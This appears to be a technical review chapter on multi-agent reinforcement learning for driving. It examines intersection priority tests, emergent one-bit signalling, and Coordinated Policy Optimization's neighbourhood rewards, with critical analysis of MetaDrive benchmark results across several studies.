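A better test of whether cars follow priority rules gives none of them a head start. In *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) trained cars to obey traffic signs and, where signs did not settle priority, to give way to cars on their right. The researchers recognised that a high rate of safe crossings did not prove that the cars respected these rules. They therefore ran a separate test in which all the cars started together, with the same current and target speeds, and reached the intersection almost simultaneously. Arrival order was then little guide to which car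 should leave first, so cars that ignored priority would often leave in the wrong order.

Across 9,000 episodes at each of three intersections, every car respected priority in 98.5% of episodes at the easiest, 99.0% at the medium one and 86.3% at the hardest, a two-lane intersection with up to eight cars. These figures are much stronger evidence that cars followed a rule, but the rule did not emerge on its own, because each car's input showed vehicles with priority over it in black and the others in white. The penalty for hitting a black one was also 1 instead of 0.5.

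### One-bit messages

In another experiment at the same nuScenes intersection, Pal and colleagues gave each car a one-bit signal, loosely modelled on a turn signal but with no preset meaning. A car received the bit only from the car in front, within 30 degrees of straight ahead. Since a collision penalises both cars, a car about to turn has some incentive to signal the car behind.

The researchers measured the result with speaker consistency, a score that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for how reliably an agent's messages match its own actions. In the version that Pal and colleagues used, it is the mutual information between the two:

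speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) · log[ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of action a and message m. Suppose a car turns right half the time and sends each message equally often. If it always sends 1 before a right turn and 0 otherwise, the score is one bit (with logarithms to base 2). The score falls to 0.28 bits if the message matches the turn 80% of the time, and to zero if the messages are unrelated to the turns.

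As sensor noise increased, speaker consistency rose, and so did the ordinary correlation between a car's message and its heading. In the project page's videos, the messages are unrelated to the cars' movements when the sensors are perfect. With noise, cars turning right tend to send one value, while those going left or straight tend to send the other. Pal and colleagues conclude that cars rely more on communication when their sensors are noisier.

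Speaker consistency is not enough to support that conclusion, because it measures only the sender's behavior. The car behind could be ignoring the bit. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the same point about such measures in general.

In practice, agents' messages can correlate with their actions even when the messages have no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents to exchange messages before playing simple games with randomly drawn payoffs. In games with two actions each, speaker consistency, a measure of how closely an agent's messages track its own actions, averaged 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it, the senders' consistency was still 0.198. The correlation arose because the same internal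 layers produced both the action and the message, so situations that led to different actions tended to lead to different messages. With separate networks for the two, consistency fell to 0.028.

This may not fully explain the cars' behavior, since a side effect of shared layers would not obviously disappear when the sensors are perfect. Lowe and colleagues recommend a more direct measure, the causal influence of communication, which is how much the receiver's choice of action shifts when the message changes and everything else stays the same. For the cars, that would mean flipping the leading car's bit and checking whether the car behind brakes differently. Without such a test, the experiment shows that the bit carries information about where the leading car is heading, but not that the following car uses that information.

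### Following distance and pedestrians

Pal and colleagues defined the safe following distance as Δs²/(2a), where Δs is the speed at which a car is closing on the one ahead and a is its maximum braking rate. The learned cars kept at least this distance 98.45% of the time. Human drivers, measured the same way from recorded car paths in nuScenes, did so 99.56% of the time.

The two figures look close, but the standard is very low. It depends only on the difference in speed and assumes that the car ahead never brakes. If a car is closing at 2 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², its safe distance is 40 centimetres. Two cars driving at 15 m/s one metre apart count as safe because neither is closing on the other, while the IDM formula gives a desired gap of 26 metres at that speed.

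A car that comes closer than the safe distance will hit the car in front even under full braking, unless that car speeds up or one of them steers away. Keeping the safe distance therefore mostly means avoiding rear-end collisions, which the reward already punishes. Because this standard is easy to meet, the failures are more informative. The learned cars failed to keep the distance 1.55% of the time, about three and a half times as often as the human drivers (0.44%).

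The pedestrian test was more demanding because it used the car's full speed rather than a difference in speeds. Up to ten pedestrians walked over a crosswalk at constant speed, and a car that hit one received a penalty of 1 and was removed from the run. Most cars stayed more than six metres away and could have stopped in time. The cars yielded without negotiation, since the pedestrians never changed pace, and the collision penalty gave them a direct reason to yield. Measuring the cars' speeds on the same stretch with the crosswalk empty would show how much they slowed for the pedestrians.

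## Rewarding a vehicle for its neighbours' success

Each car in Pal and colleagues' experiments received a reward for its own trip alone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, developed a method that also rewards a vehicle when the vehicles around it do well. Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO) mixes the two rewards, and during training it adjusts the mix to suit the traffic as a whole. ("Self-driven particles" is a term for birds in a flock, cars in traffic and other things that each pursue their own course while reacting to whatever is nearby.)

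### Why not a selfish reward, or a shared one?

The vehicles drive in a simulator called MetaDrive, on roads such as a four-way intersection without signals. Each run starts with 10 to 40 vehicles. Each vehicle observes its own motion, its route and 72 LiDAR-like distances to nearby vehicles. The same network drives every vehicle, controlling its steering and acceleration directly.

According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the simulator's default reward gives a vehicle 1 for each metre of progress along its route, up to 0.1 per step for speed, 10 for arriving and −5 for crashing or leaving the road. It has no term for yielding. *COIN* (2026), a later study of cooperative driving, uses the same values and describes them as widely adopted.

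Peng and colleagues found that vehicles trained only on their own individual rewards tended to rush into the middle of the intersection, where they jammed and crashed. A vehicle that forces its way in makes progress sooner, but others have to brake for it. A crash can also harm other vehicles, because the simulator leaves the wreck on the road for two seconds and any vehicle that hits it counts as crashed too.

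An obvious remedy, giving every vehicle the average reward of all the vehicles on the road, makes it hard to tell what any one vehicle contributed. Suppose the rewards of 40 vehicles vary independently and by similar amounts, and one vehicle's action changes only its own reward. In the average, the effect of that action is 40 times smaller, but the random variation is only about six times smaller (the square root of 40). The vehicle would therefore need roughly 40 times as much experience to detect the effect. When Peng and colleagues tried this reward, no vehicle reached its destination in any of their five environments. They also object that a fully shared reward can lead a vehicle to sacrifice itself for the group, which is unrealistic in a traffic simulation.

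### The neighbourhood reward and its weight

CoPO's compromise is to count only the vehicles nearby. At each step, it computes

neighbourhood reward = sum of the rewards of vehicles within 10 metres / number of those vehicles

coordinated reward = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · neighbourhood reward

The angle φ is the local coordination factor, which sets how much a vehicle weighs its neighbours' reward against its own.

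| φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on neighbours' reward | What raises the vehicle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | 0 | −1 | Only its neighbours doing badly |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | Only its own success |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both equally |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Only its neighbours' success |

Peng and colleagues call a vehicle at −90° sadistic, one at 0° egoistic and one at 90° altruistic. They leave out angles beyond this range, which would reward a vehicle for its own failures.

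The two weights at 45° add up to more than 1, but this doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank. Killing and colleagues' cooperativeness number, which ran from 0 to 0.5, covers the same preferences as angles from 0° to 45°. Researchers still use the angle, for example to control how selfish or considerate simulated drivers are in *SocialDriveGen* (2025).

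In a queue with 7 metres between the centres of successive cars, only the cars directly ahead and behind are within the 10-metre range, so a vehicle that holds up ten others loses reward for the delay to just one of them. The neighbourhood reward also stops when the vehicle's own trip ends. If the vehicle crashes, its reward at that step includes its own penalty and that of the car it hit, but not the delay its wreck then causes, whatever the value of φ.

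### Where the angle comes from

Peng and colleagues took the angle from social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. Wim Liebrand's ring measure, published in 1984, estimates it from choices about money. According to UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, each participant makes 24 choices between two options. In one, option A gives the participant $14.50 and costs another person $3.90, while option B gives the participant $13.00 and costs the other person $7.00. Anyone who picks B gives up $1.50 to make the other person $3.10 worse off. With the cosine and sine weights above, only a person whose angle is below about −26° would pick B.

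The name comes from a graph with the participant's own money on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical one. The options lie around a circle. Adding up the participant's choices gives a point, and its direction from the centre is the participant's angle. People who always take the most for themselves end up near 0°, people who maximise the joint total near 45°, and competitive people, who maximise their lead over the other person, near −45°.

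Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues applied the same weights to human drivers in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They estimated the drivers' angles from 92 recorded highway merges and reduced the error in predicting their paths by up to 25%, compared with a model in which the drivers did not interact.

The formula captures only part of what psychologists mean by a prosocial person. As Schwarting and colleagues note, prosocial people also tend to reduce differences between their own outcomes and other people's. A vehicle at 45° has no incentive to do this, because the formula gives it the same reward whether its own outcome is 1 and its neighbour's is 0, or both are 0.5.

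### When yielding pays

Suppose a vehicle at a junction can rush or yield. These numbers are invented, and the neighbours' average leaves the vehicle itself out.

| | Own reward | Neighbours' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Yield | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At φ = 0°, rushing wins by 1.0 to 0.4. At 45°, rushing is worth 0.71 · 1.0 − 0.71 · 0.25, or about 0.53, and yielding is worth about 0.71. Yielding is better whenever

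0.4 cos(φ) + 0.6 sin(φ) > 1.0 cos(φ) − 0.25 sin(φ)

which simplifies to 0.85 sin(φ) > 0.6 cos(φ), or tan(φ) > 0.71. The threshold is about 35°. In words, yielding costs the vehicle 0.6 and gains its neighbours 0.85 on average, so it pays once a neighbour's reward counts for at least 71% as much as the vehicle's own.

The threshold depends on how many neighbours benefit. If there are five and yielding helps only one of them, by 0.85, the average rises by only 0.17, and yielding is not worthwhile until φ passes 74°. Yielding to one car therefore counts for less when other cars are nearby, even though the yielding vehicle loses just as much and the other car gains just as much. Adding up the neighbours' rewards instead of averaging them would avoid this, and *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) does so in its MetaDrive experiments. However, if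 the weight is fixed, the neighbours' combined reward grows with the number of cars nearby and may outweigh the vehicle's own.

The threshold also depends on whether a vehicle counts as one of its own neighbours. Peng and colleagues' formula averages over every vehicle within 10 metres of the vehicle's position, which, taken literally, includes the vehicle itself. In the example, including it raises the threshold from 35° to 78° with one neighbour, 51° with three and 40° with ten. A vehicle at 90° with one neighbour would then weigh its own reward and its neighbour's equally, which is hardly altruistic, so the labels for the angles fit better if the average leaves the vehicle out. However, leaving it out requires a special rule for when no other vehicle is near, because there is then nothing to average. Anyone reusing decisionforce's *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, the official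 implementation, should check which version it computes before comparing its angles with those from other work.

### Separate estimates for separate rewards

CoPO uses PPO but calculates two advantages for each action, one for the vehicle and one for its neighbours. It therefore trains one value network to predict the vehicle's own future reward and another to predict the neighbourhood reward. For each of the two, in its simplest form,

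advantage = reward now + 0.99 · predicted value of the next situation − predicted value of the current one

CoPO then combines the results with the same weights as before:

coordinated advantage = cos(φ) · own advantage + sin(φ) · neighbourhood advantage

Suppose a vehicle brakes for a crossing car, and the result is 2 points worse than expected for the vehicle and 3 points better than expected for its neighbours. The coordinated advantage is −2 at φ = 0° and −0.2 at 30°, so at both angles training makes braking in that situation less likely. At 45° it is +0.7, so training makes braking more likely.

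A single network for the mixed reward would have to predict a different quantity every time φ changed. With separate networks, each prediction task stays the same and CoPO applies φ afterwards. This also makes it easy to calculate how a different φ would have changed what a vehicle learned from a recorded action, which CoPO uses to tune φ.

### Tuning the angle for everyone

Peng and colleagues first ran a small experiment on a simplified roundabout to see whether the angle mattered. In every training run, they gave each vehicle a random angle between 0° and 90° and included it in the policy's input. After training, they tested the policy with all the vehicles set to the same angle, and repeated the test at different angles. The success rate peaked at a particular angle, which suggested that vehicles could do better as a group by giving their neighbours some weight. Because every vehicle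 had the same angle in each test, the experiment does not show how a vehicle that gives weight to its neighbours would do among vehicles that give them none.

CoPO learns the best angle, because searching for it by hand on every road would be laborious. It draws each new vehicle's φ from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution's mean and standard deviation during training. The mean starts at zero, so the vehicles are nearly selfish at first, and the standard deviation starts at 0.1 (about 6° if the unit is radians). A vehicle keeps its angle for its whole trip. Peng and colleagues decided against a network that would choose φ at every step because they expected it to make the training signal too noisy. Schwarting and colleagues, by contrast, describe a human driver whose estimated angle rose within a few seconds as the driver let another car merge, and then fell again.

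Each round of training has two levels:

1. The vehicles drive for 1,024 steps, and CoPO updates the shared policy to raise the coordinated reward, using the current angles.
2. CoPO adjusts the distribution of angles to raise everyone's reward, using the same recorded driving.

The second level uses a measure of all the vehicles' rewards. Vehicles come and go, and training requires a number for each one, so CoPO credits every vehicle on the road with the average reward at that step rather than using the total over all vehicles and steps. If three vehicles receive rewards of 1, 2 and 6, each is credited with the average, 3, and the total is still 9. A third value network predicts this credit.

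Peng and colleagues argue that if every vehicle maximises its credit, the total reward is as high as possible. The vehicles' credits do add up to the total, but one vehicle can also gain credit by taking it from another. Suppose car A is about to arrive and earn 10, while car B will earn 1 per step for ten steps. If A arrives on the first step, its credit is 5.5. If it parks and arrives on the tenth, its credit is 10. The total reward is 20 either way, so the credit A gains by staying on the road all comes from B. In CoPO this can distort only the choice of φ, since the policy itself is trained on the coordinated reward.

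To adjust φ, CoPO asks how a slightly different angle would have changed the policy update, and how that change would have affected everyone's reward. By the chain rule,

effect of φ on everyone's reward = effect of the policy on everyone's reward × effect of φ on the policy

A policy has thousands of adjustable numbers, so both factors on the right are long lists. Multiplying them means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

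A simplified version makes the logic clearer. Ignoring PPO's limit on the size of updates, the update is a mixture of two pushes on the policy, one that would raise vehicles' own rewards and one that would raise their neighbours'. Let a be how much the first push would improve everyone's reward, and b how much the second would. With angle φ, the combined update improves everyone's reward by about

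a cos(φ) + b sin(φ)

A small increase in φ changes this by b cos(φ) − a sin(φ) per radian. CoPO raises φ when that rate is positive and lowers it when the rate is negative. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, CoPO raises φ from zero to about 27°, where tan(φ) = b/a = 0.5. Both a and b change as the vehicles learn, so the best angle changes too.

This calculation covers the effect of only one policy update. Many conventions help only after other drivers have learned to rely on them, so a courtesy of this kind may not raise φ at first.

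In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the mean angle rose gradually during training, at different speeds on different roads. This is weak evidence that weighing neighbours' rewards helped everyone. At φ = 0° the formula reduces to b, so the angle starts to rise if helping neighbours helps the average vehicle at all. We should expect that it does, because the neighbours are part of that average.

The standard deviation fell, and Peng and colleagues conclude that reducing the noise in φ can improve everyone's reward. In the simplified version this happens almost automatically. CoPO's policy receives only the vehicle's local observation, which does not include φ, unlike in the roundabout experiment. It therefore cannot learn one style for high angles and another for low ones. Averaged over a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (in radians), the improvement is

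exp(−σ²/2) · [a cos(μ) + b sin(μ)]

As long as the part in brackets is positive, a smaller standard deviation σ always makes the result larger, so the fall in σ is not evidence that traffic works better when drivers have similar attitudes. Testing that would require vehicles that can observe their own angle and act on it, as in the reward conditioning that Killing and colleagues used.

### In what sense the yielding is emergent

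Peng and colleagues write that negotiation and other social behaviours emerge naturally from CoPO. The particular manoeuvres are emergent, since the reward includes no term for yielding, the intersection has no signals to direct traffic, and training uses no human driving data. However, the designers built in an incentive to help other vehicles, which encourages these manoeuvres. Each vehicle's reward depends on how other vehicles fare, and the outer level of training sets how strongly, according to what benefits the group.

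The vehicles also cut in on one another and rush ahead. They all use the same policy and cannot observe their own angles, so differences in their behaviour must come from their situations and the randomness in their actions, not from some vehicles having drawn selfish angles.

Peng and colleagues use "negotiation" to mean that vehicles respond to one another based on their own observations, without sending messages. Their example is a plot of the paths of three vehicles as they settle who goes first. The plot covers about five seconds before and after the moment shown. It is consistent with a back-and-forth, but it does not show whether any of the vehicles would have acted differently if another had moved differently.

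Yielding can also benefit a purely selfish vehicle, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because a crash ends the trip. Suppose the rest of a vehicle's trip is worth 60 points if it goes now. Waiting five seconds, or 25 steps, reduces that to about 47 at a discount of 0.99 per step. If the vehicle crashes, it gets −5 instead. A selfish vehicle should therefore wait if going first carries more than about a 20% risk of a crash.

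Adding the other driver's interests lowers that limit. Suppose that the other vehicle's trip is also worth 60, that it would have to wait five seconds if the first vehicle went ahead, and that all of its reward counts, even beyond 10 metres. At φ = 20°, the first vehicle should then wait if the risk is above about 10%, and at 45° it should wait if there is any risk.

In this example, a selfish vehicle would thus yield in the most dangerous encounters anyway, and the neighbourhood reward adds yielding in the less dangerous ones. Crediting CoPO with a particular instance of yielding requires knowing that a selfishly trained vehicle would have gone ahead in the same position.

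The example also shows a limit of the method. If both vehicles are at 45° and in the same position, they have the same reason to wait and may both stop, like the two very cooperative cars that hesitated on the narrow street in Killing and colleagues' study.

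## Intersection, roundabout and tollgate tests of neighbourhood rewards

To test whether weighing neighbours' rewards improves traffic, Peng and colleagues trained vehicles with CoPO and with purely selfish rewards on five roads in MetaDrive.

| Environment | Vehicles at the start | Layout and task |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | Four entrances and two lanes. Vehicles merge into the circle and leave it again. |
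| Intersection | 30 | A four-way crossing without signals, with two-way traffic and U-turns. |
| Tollgate | 40 | Narrow roads open onto a wide area with several gates. Each vehicle must stop in a gate for three seconds. |
| Bottleneck | 20 | The road narrows in the middle, so vehicles have to let one another in. |
| Parking Lot | 10 | Eight parking spaces. Vehicles drive in or out and may reverse to make room. |

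A vehicle fails if it crashes or leaves the road. As soon as one arrives or fails, a new one enters, so the road stays busy. A run lasts 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds. The team trained each policy for about a million steps (55 hours of traffic) and repeated the training eight times with different random seeds.

Peng and colleagues mainly compared CoPO with independent learning, which used PPO and one shared network, as CoPO does. They also tried two variations on independent learning. In mean-field training, the network that predicts future reward also receives the average state of nearby vehicles. In curriculum learning, training starts with a quarter of the vehicles and adds the rest in stages.

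### What the scores measure

Peng and colleagues score a whole population of vehicles in three ways:

- Success rate is the share of vehicles in a run that reach their destinations.
- Efficiency is the number of arrivals minus the number of failures, divided by the length of the run.
- Safety is the number of failures, so a lower count is better.

These measures can rank the same traffic differently. Suppose that in one run, cautious traffic has 40 vehicles get through and 2 fail, while hasty traffic has 100 get through and 25 fail. The cautious traffic has a higher success rate (95% against 80%) and far fewer failures, but the hasty traffic is about twice as efficient, with 75 net arrivals (arrivals minus failures) against 38. If every vehicle stood still, the safety score would be the best possible because there would be no failures, but no vehicle would arrive.

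*COIN* reported a similar result in 2026 when it compared several methods at the Intersection. One was a selfish learner using TD3, an algorithm that, unlike PPO, keeps reusing stored driving experience. Its success rate was slightly lower than CoPO's (73% against 75%) and it had more failures per run (37 against 20), but its efficiency was higher (60 net arrivals per run against 49). By these figures, about 97 of its vehicles arrived in each run, compared with about 69 of CoPO's. Which traffic is better depends on how many extra arrivals are worth a crash. The efficiency score subtracts only one arrival for each failure, which gives crashes too little weight.

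All three scores also mix coordination with basic driving skill. In the same study's Bottleneck runs, 19% of CoPO's vehicles left the road and 11% collided with another vehicle. Some of those that left the road may have swerved to avoid another vehicle, but others probably steered badly.

### The 2021 results

The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are variants of CoPO that help to explain its results.

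| | Independent learning | CoPO | Angles fixed near zero | Neighbours' reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.81 ± 1.95 | 73.67 ± 3.71 | 62.38 ± 7.26 | 65.70 ± 2.21 |
| Intersection | 60.47 ± 5.79 | 78.97 ± 4.23 | 70.23 ± 2.72 | 66.83 ± 2.16 |
| Tollgate | 82.90 ± 2.81 | 86.13 ± 1.76 | 60.47 ± 5.80 | 57.30 ± 3.46 |
| Bottleneck | 72.43 ± 3.79 | 79.68 ± 2.91 | 71.29 ± 3.27 | 71.62 ± 1.22 |
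| Parking Lot | 61.05 ± 2.81 | 65.04 ± 1.59 | 59.14 ± 1.29 | 6.34 ± 1.44 |

CoPO had the highest success rate on every road. Its lead over independent learning was 18.5 percentage points at the Intersection, 7 at the Bottleneck and 3 to 4 elsewhere. Mean-field training came second at the Intersection with 67.74%, 11 points behind CoPO.

At the Roundabout and the Tollgate, the spreads of the results for CoPO and independent learning overlap. If these spreads are standard deviations over the eight training runs, the two averages differ by about 1.9 standard errors at the Roundabout, 2.8 at the Tollgate and 7.3 at the Intersection. Chance could plausibly explain the difference at the Roundabout, but not the one at the Intersection.

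CoPO also did better on efficiency and safety. Peng and colleagues plot those scores only on a scale from the worst run to the best, so the size of the improvements is hard to judge.

### How much of the gain comes from concern for others?

The two variants on the right of the table test whether consideration for neighbours is what helped. (A third used the fully shared reward, which failed on every road.)

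In the first variant, each vehicle draws its angle from the narrow distribution around 0° that CoPO starts with, but the distribution never changes. Some vehicles therefore give their neighbours' rewards a slightly positive weight and others a slightly negative one, with an average of zero. Averaged over these angles, the policy gradient is 99.5% of the gradient from a vehicle's own reward, and the neighbours' rewards add nothing. The results should therefore be close to those of independent learning.

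Success was 10 points higher than with independent learning at the Intersection, 8 points lower at the Roundabout and 22 points lower at the Tollgate. The gain at the Intersection was more than half of CoPO's, even though the vehicles had no concern for others on average. Random variation in the angles might have helped, the two programs might have differed in some other way, or the independent learner might have done unusually badly. Peng and colleagues do not explain these differences.

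The variant's result at the Tollgate, 60.47 ± 5.80, is almost identical to independent learning's at the Intersection, 60.47 ± 5.79. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before relying on either number.

Peng and colleagues include this variant to show that learning the angle works better than fixing it, and it does on every road, by 6 to 26 points. But the apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. At the Tollgate, learning the angle beats the variant by 26 points and independent learning by 3. At the Intersection, it beats the variant by 9 points and independent learning by 18.5. Running CoPO's own code with every angle fixed at exactly zero would give a cleaner baseline.

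The second variant replaces a vehicle's own reward with its neighbours' average. At the Intersection, this still beat independent learning by 6 points, which is some evidence that selfishness hurt performance there, but it lowered success by 26 points at the Tollgate and by 55 in the Parking Lot. One possible reason for the difference is that a vehicle that keeps moving on a through road also clears the way for those behind it, so helping its neighbours usually involves making progress itself. Parking neatly helps others much less. At the Tollgate, a neighbour in a gate has to wait three seconds whatever the vehicle does, so the neighbour's reward is a poor guide to how well the vehicle is driving.

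### Unfamiliar traffic

Peng and colleagues also tested the trained policies with different numbers of vehicles. At the Roundabout and the Intersection, policies trained with independent learning and mean-field methods did worse on emptier roads than on crowded ones. Fewer vehicles should make coordination easier, so these policies had probably adapted to the particular traffic they trained in. CoPO's policies did not do worse with fewer vehicles on those two roads, but every method did to some extent in the Parking Lot.

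*COIN* repeated this kind of test with 6 to 36 vehicles at the Intersection. Its method, which adds the average reward of all vehicles to each vehicle's own reward, succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than 24 vehicles and 84% of the time with 36. One would expect this pattern if crowding were the main difficulty.

In another test, Peng and colleagues put a quarter, half or three quarters of the vehicles under the control of a rule-based driver that combined the IDM formula with rules for changing lanes and stopping in an emergency. With a quarter replaced, the success rate at the Tollgate fell from 83% to 44% for the independently trained population, but only from 86.1% to 85.7% for CoPO's. With three quarters replaced, CoPO's population had a success rate of 82% at the Intersection, slightly higher than when CoPO controlled every vehicle, while the independently trained population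 had a rate of 54%.

This is good evidence that CoPO's vehicles had not merely learned to rely on one another's habits, at least on those two roads. In the Parking Lot, however, CoPO's success rate fell from 65% to 39% when three quarters of the vehicles were replaced, below the 50% of the independently trained population. Parking requires vehicles to make room for one another in ways that following and lane-changing rules hardly cover, so the rule-based vehicles may have been especially hard to coordinate with. The results are reported without spreads, and it is unclear whether the success rates include the rule-based vehicles.

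Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's robustness to its use of varied angles in training. This is doubtful because the policy cannot observe a vehicle's angle, so varying the angles does not expose vehicles to a wider range of partners, unlike varying the cooperativeness values in Killing and colleagues' narrow-street experiment. CoPO may instead be robust because considerate vehicles leave more room, which helps with any partner. Testing the variant with angles near zero in the same mixed traffic would help separate these explanations, since it has varied angles but no concern for others on average.

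### Later runs on the same roads

Several studies have since repeated the comparison between independent learning and CoPO. *MetaDrive* (2021), which presents the simulator, used version 0.2.5 and attributes its different numbers to changes in the simulator. Another set of results for the same version appears in metadriverse's *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results*, a page that accompanies the simulator. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *COIN* ran both methods as baselines for their own methods.

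In each cell, the first number is the success rate of independent learning with PPO and the second is CoPO's, in percent.

| | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking Lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 71 / 74 | 60 / 79 | 83 / 86 | 72 / 80 | 61 / 65 |
| *MetaDrive* | 65 / 74 | 74 / 78 | 75 / 80 | 74 / 73 | 21 / 21 |
| metadriverse | 66 / 73 | 72 / 79 | 4 / 27 | 24 / 47 | 17 / 20 |
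| *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* | 85 / 80 | 72 / 73 | 8 / 0 | 9 / 75 | – |
| *COIN* | 67 / 69 | 70 / 75 | – | 71 / 71 | – |

At the Intersection, CoPO outperformed independent learning every time, by 18.5 points in the original paper and by 1 to 8 points in the later studies. CoPO's success rate hardly changed across the first three sets of results. Its lead shrank mostly because independent learning succeeded 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 60% in the original paper.

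A baseline in that range would also explain the puzzling variant in which angles were drawn near zero. Its vehicles succeeded 70% of the time, which is about the rate for selfish learners in the later studies and the rate expected from the arithmetic. If the baseline was in that range, concern for neighbours raises success at the Intersection by perhaps 5 to 9 percentage points, and replacing a vehicle's own reward entirely does not help. However, the simulator changed between the studies, so the later baselines cannot establish the correct figure for 2021.

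The Tollgate results are much less stable, so small differences between methods there are weak evidence that one method is better. Independent learning succeeded 83%, 75%, 4% and 8% of the time in the four studies that included it, and two of those figures come from the same version of the simulator. The metadriverse figures are also inflated, because they use each run's highest success rate at any point in training. CoPO's 27% there has a spread of 26 points, so some runs learned the task much better than others. decisionforce, which publishes CoPO's code, warns that changes in the simulator greatly affect the performance of trained vehicles.

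Other changes to training sometimes helped as much as a neighbourhood reward. Curriculum learning beat CoPO at the Roundabout in *MetaDrive*, by 82% to 74%. On the benchmark page, it also led at the Tollgate (37% to 27%) and the Bottleneck (61% to 47%), although the spreads there are large. Starting with fewer vehicles probably gives a learner time to master steering before it meets heavy traffic.

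The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. In *COIN*, the selfish learner using TD3 succeeded 81% of the time at the Roundabout and 88% at the Bottleneck, compared with 69% and 71% for CoPO. CoPO did better only at the Intersection, by less than 3 percentage points. COIN's own method had the highest success rate on all three roads, at 89% to 96%.

The size of the penalties can make a large difference too. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* varied the penalties for unsafe driving at the Bottleneck. At the normal level, independent learning succeeded 9% of the time and CoPO 75%. The figures were 58% and 72% with penalties five times as large, and 18% and 66% with penalties ten times as large. The neighbourhood reward made the success rate less sensitive to the penalty size, but CoPO's lead still ranged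 from 14 to 66 percentage points, so a comparison at a single penalty level could be misleading.

### Who gives way?

The evidence that the vehicles learned to yield consists of plotted paths, since even a reliably higher success rate would not show this. Peng and colleagues plot every path in a single run on each road and mark where vehicles failed. They also pick out scenes in which vehicles yield, queue, overtake or cut in, and describe some vehicles reversing to leave others more room.

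In one of the selected scenes, two vehicles wait for a third to pass. In another, a vehicle brakes suddenly for one crossing its path. When one vehicle cuts in, the other gives way in one scene but keeps going in another, and the two crash. There are no counts of how often each kind of encounter occurred, either for CoPO's vehicles or for vehicles trained selfishly. CoPO's vehicles may have yielded more often, or they may have driven more slowly into the crossing and had fewer close encounters.

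The queues at the Tollgate are partly built into the task. A vehicle fails if it leaves its gate before the three seconds are up, so any vehicle directly behind it has to wait. The policy also receives two inputs, which indicate whether a vehicle is in a gate and whether something is blocking the gate. Even an IDM car, without these inputs, would queue there.

Peng and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty at the Tollgate is dealing with the gates. In curriculum learning, success dropped clearly on the other roads each time more vehicles joined, but not at the Tollgate, where vehicles did better in the final, busiest stage than in the first. Choosing between free gates and merging again after them would involve more negotiation than waiting in line, but the success rate does not separate these parts of the trip.

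In a 2025 control experiment, vehicles usually succeeded in the Intersection and Tollgate tests without learning whose turn it was. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* gives each vehicle a policy that picks a manoeuvre and a lower-level controller that carries it out. The controller uses control barrier functions, mathematical limits on each action designed to keep the vehicle out of unsafe positions. The full system succeeded 97% of the time at the Intersection and 99% at the Tollgate. When the researchers replaced the learned choice of manoeuvre with a random one, it still succeeded 86% and 91% of the time.

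Vehicles choosing manoeuvres at random therefore did better at the Intersection than CoPO's did in any of the five sets of results. Their controllers often brake for other vehicles, but none of the vehicles has learned when to go first. Random choice mainly increased delay. The average time on the road, divided by the success rate, rose from 317 steps to 574 at the Intersection and from 369 to 713 at the Tollgate. So delay is likely to be a better sign of coordination than success alone, but it must be adjusted for success because crashes remove vehicles and can let the rest travel faster. At the Roundabout and the Bottleneck, random choice also cut success to 68% and 65%, so the choice of manoeuvre mattered for safety there as well.

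Later studies that reuse these environments mostly report scores for the whole population. *COIN* separates collisions from departures from the road. At the Intersection, CoPO's vehicles collided in 16.4% of cases and those trained by independent learning in 18.0%, so fewer collisions account for less than a third of CoPO's 5-point lead there. The rest came from fewer vehicles leaving the road or failing to finish. For yielding and overtaking, however, *COIN* relies on videos and plotted paths, as Peng and colleagues do.

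Two other studies pool the vehicles' rewards. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the sum of all vehicles' rewards in training and reports roughly the same collective reward as two standard methods. Collective reward is a weaker measure of yielding than the success rate, since vehicles earn most of it by travelling farther. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) also combines individual rewards into one, but puts only 10 vehicles in each environment, a much easier test of coordination than the original 30 or 40.

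A direct measurement would start from moments when two vehicles would collide if both kept their speed and course. In each case, researchers could record which vehicle slowed, which went first and how much time each lost. They could then reset the simulator to the same moment, put the selfishly trained policy in control of one vehicle and see whether it brakes too. They could also make the other vehicle stop from that moment and check whether the first one responds.

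Vehicles in the Parking Lot may have to back out of a space anyway, so researchers could compare how often they reverse when another vehicle is waiting to get past with how often they do so when no other vehicle is near. At the Tollgate, researchers could remove the three-second stop and the input for a blocked gate, then check whether vehicles approaching a busy gate still line up or try to push in.

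## Other rewards that make vehicles weigh each other's interests

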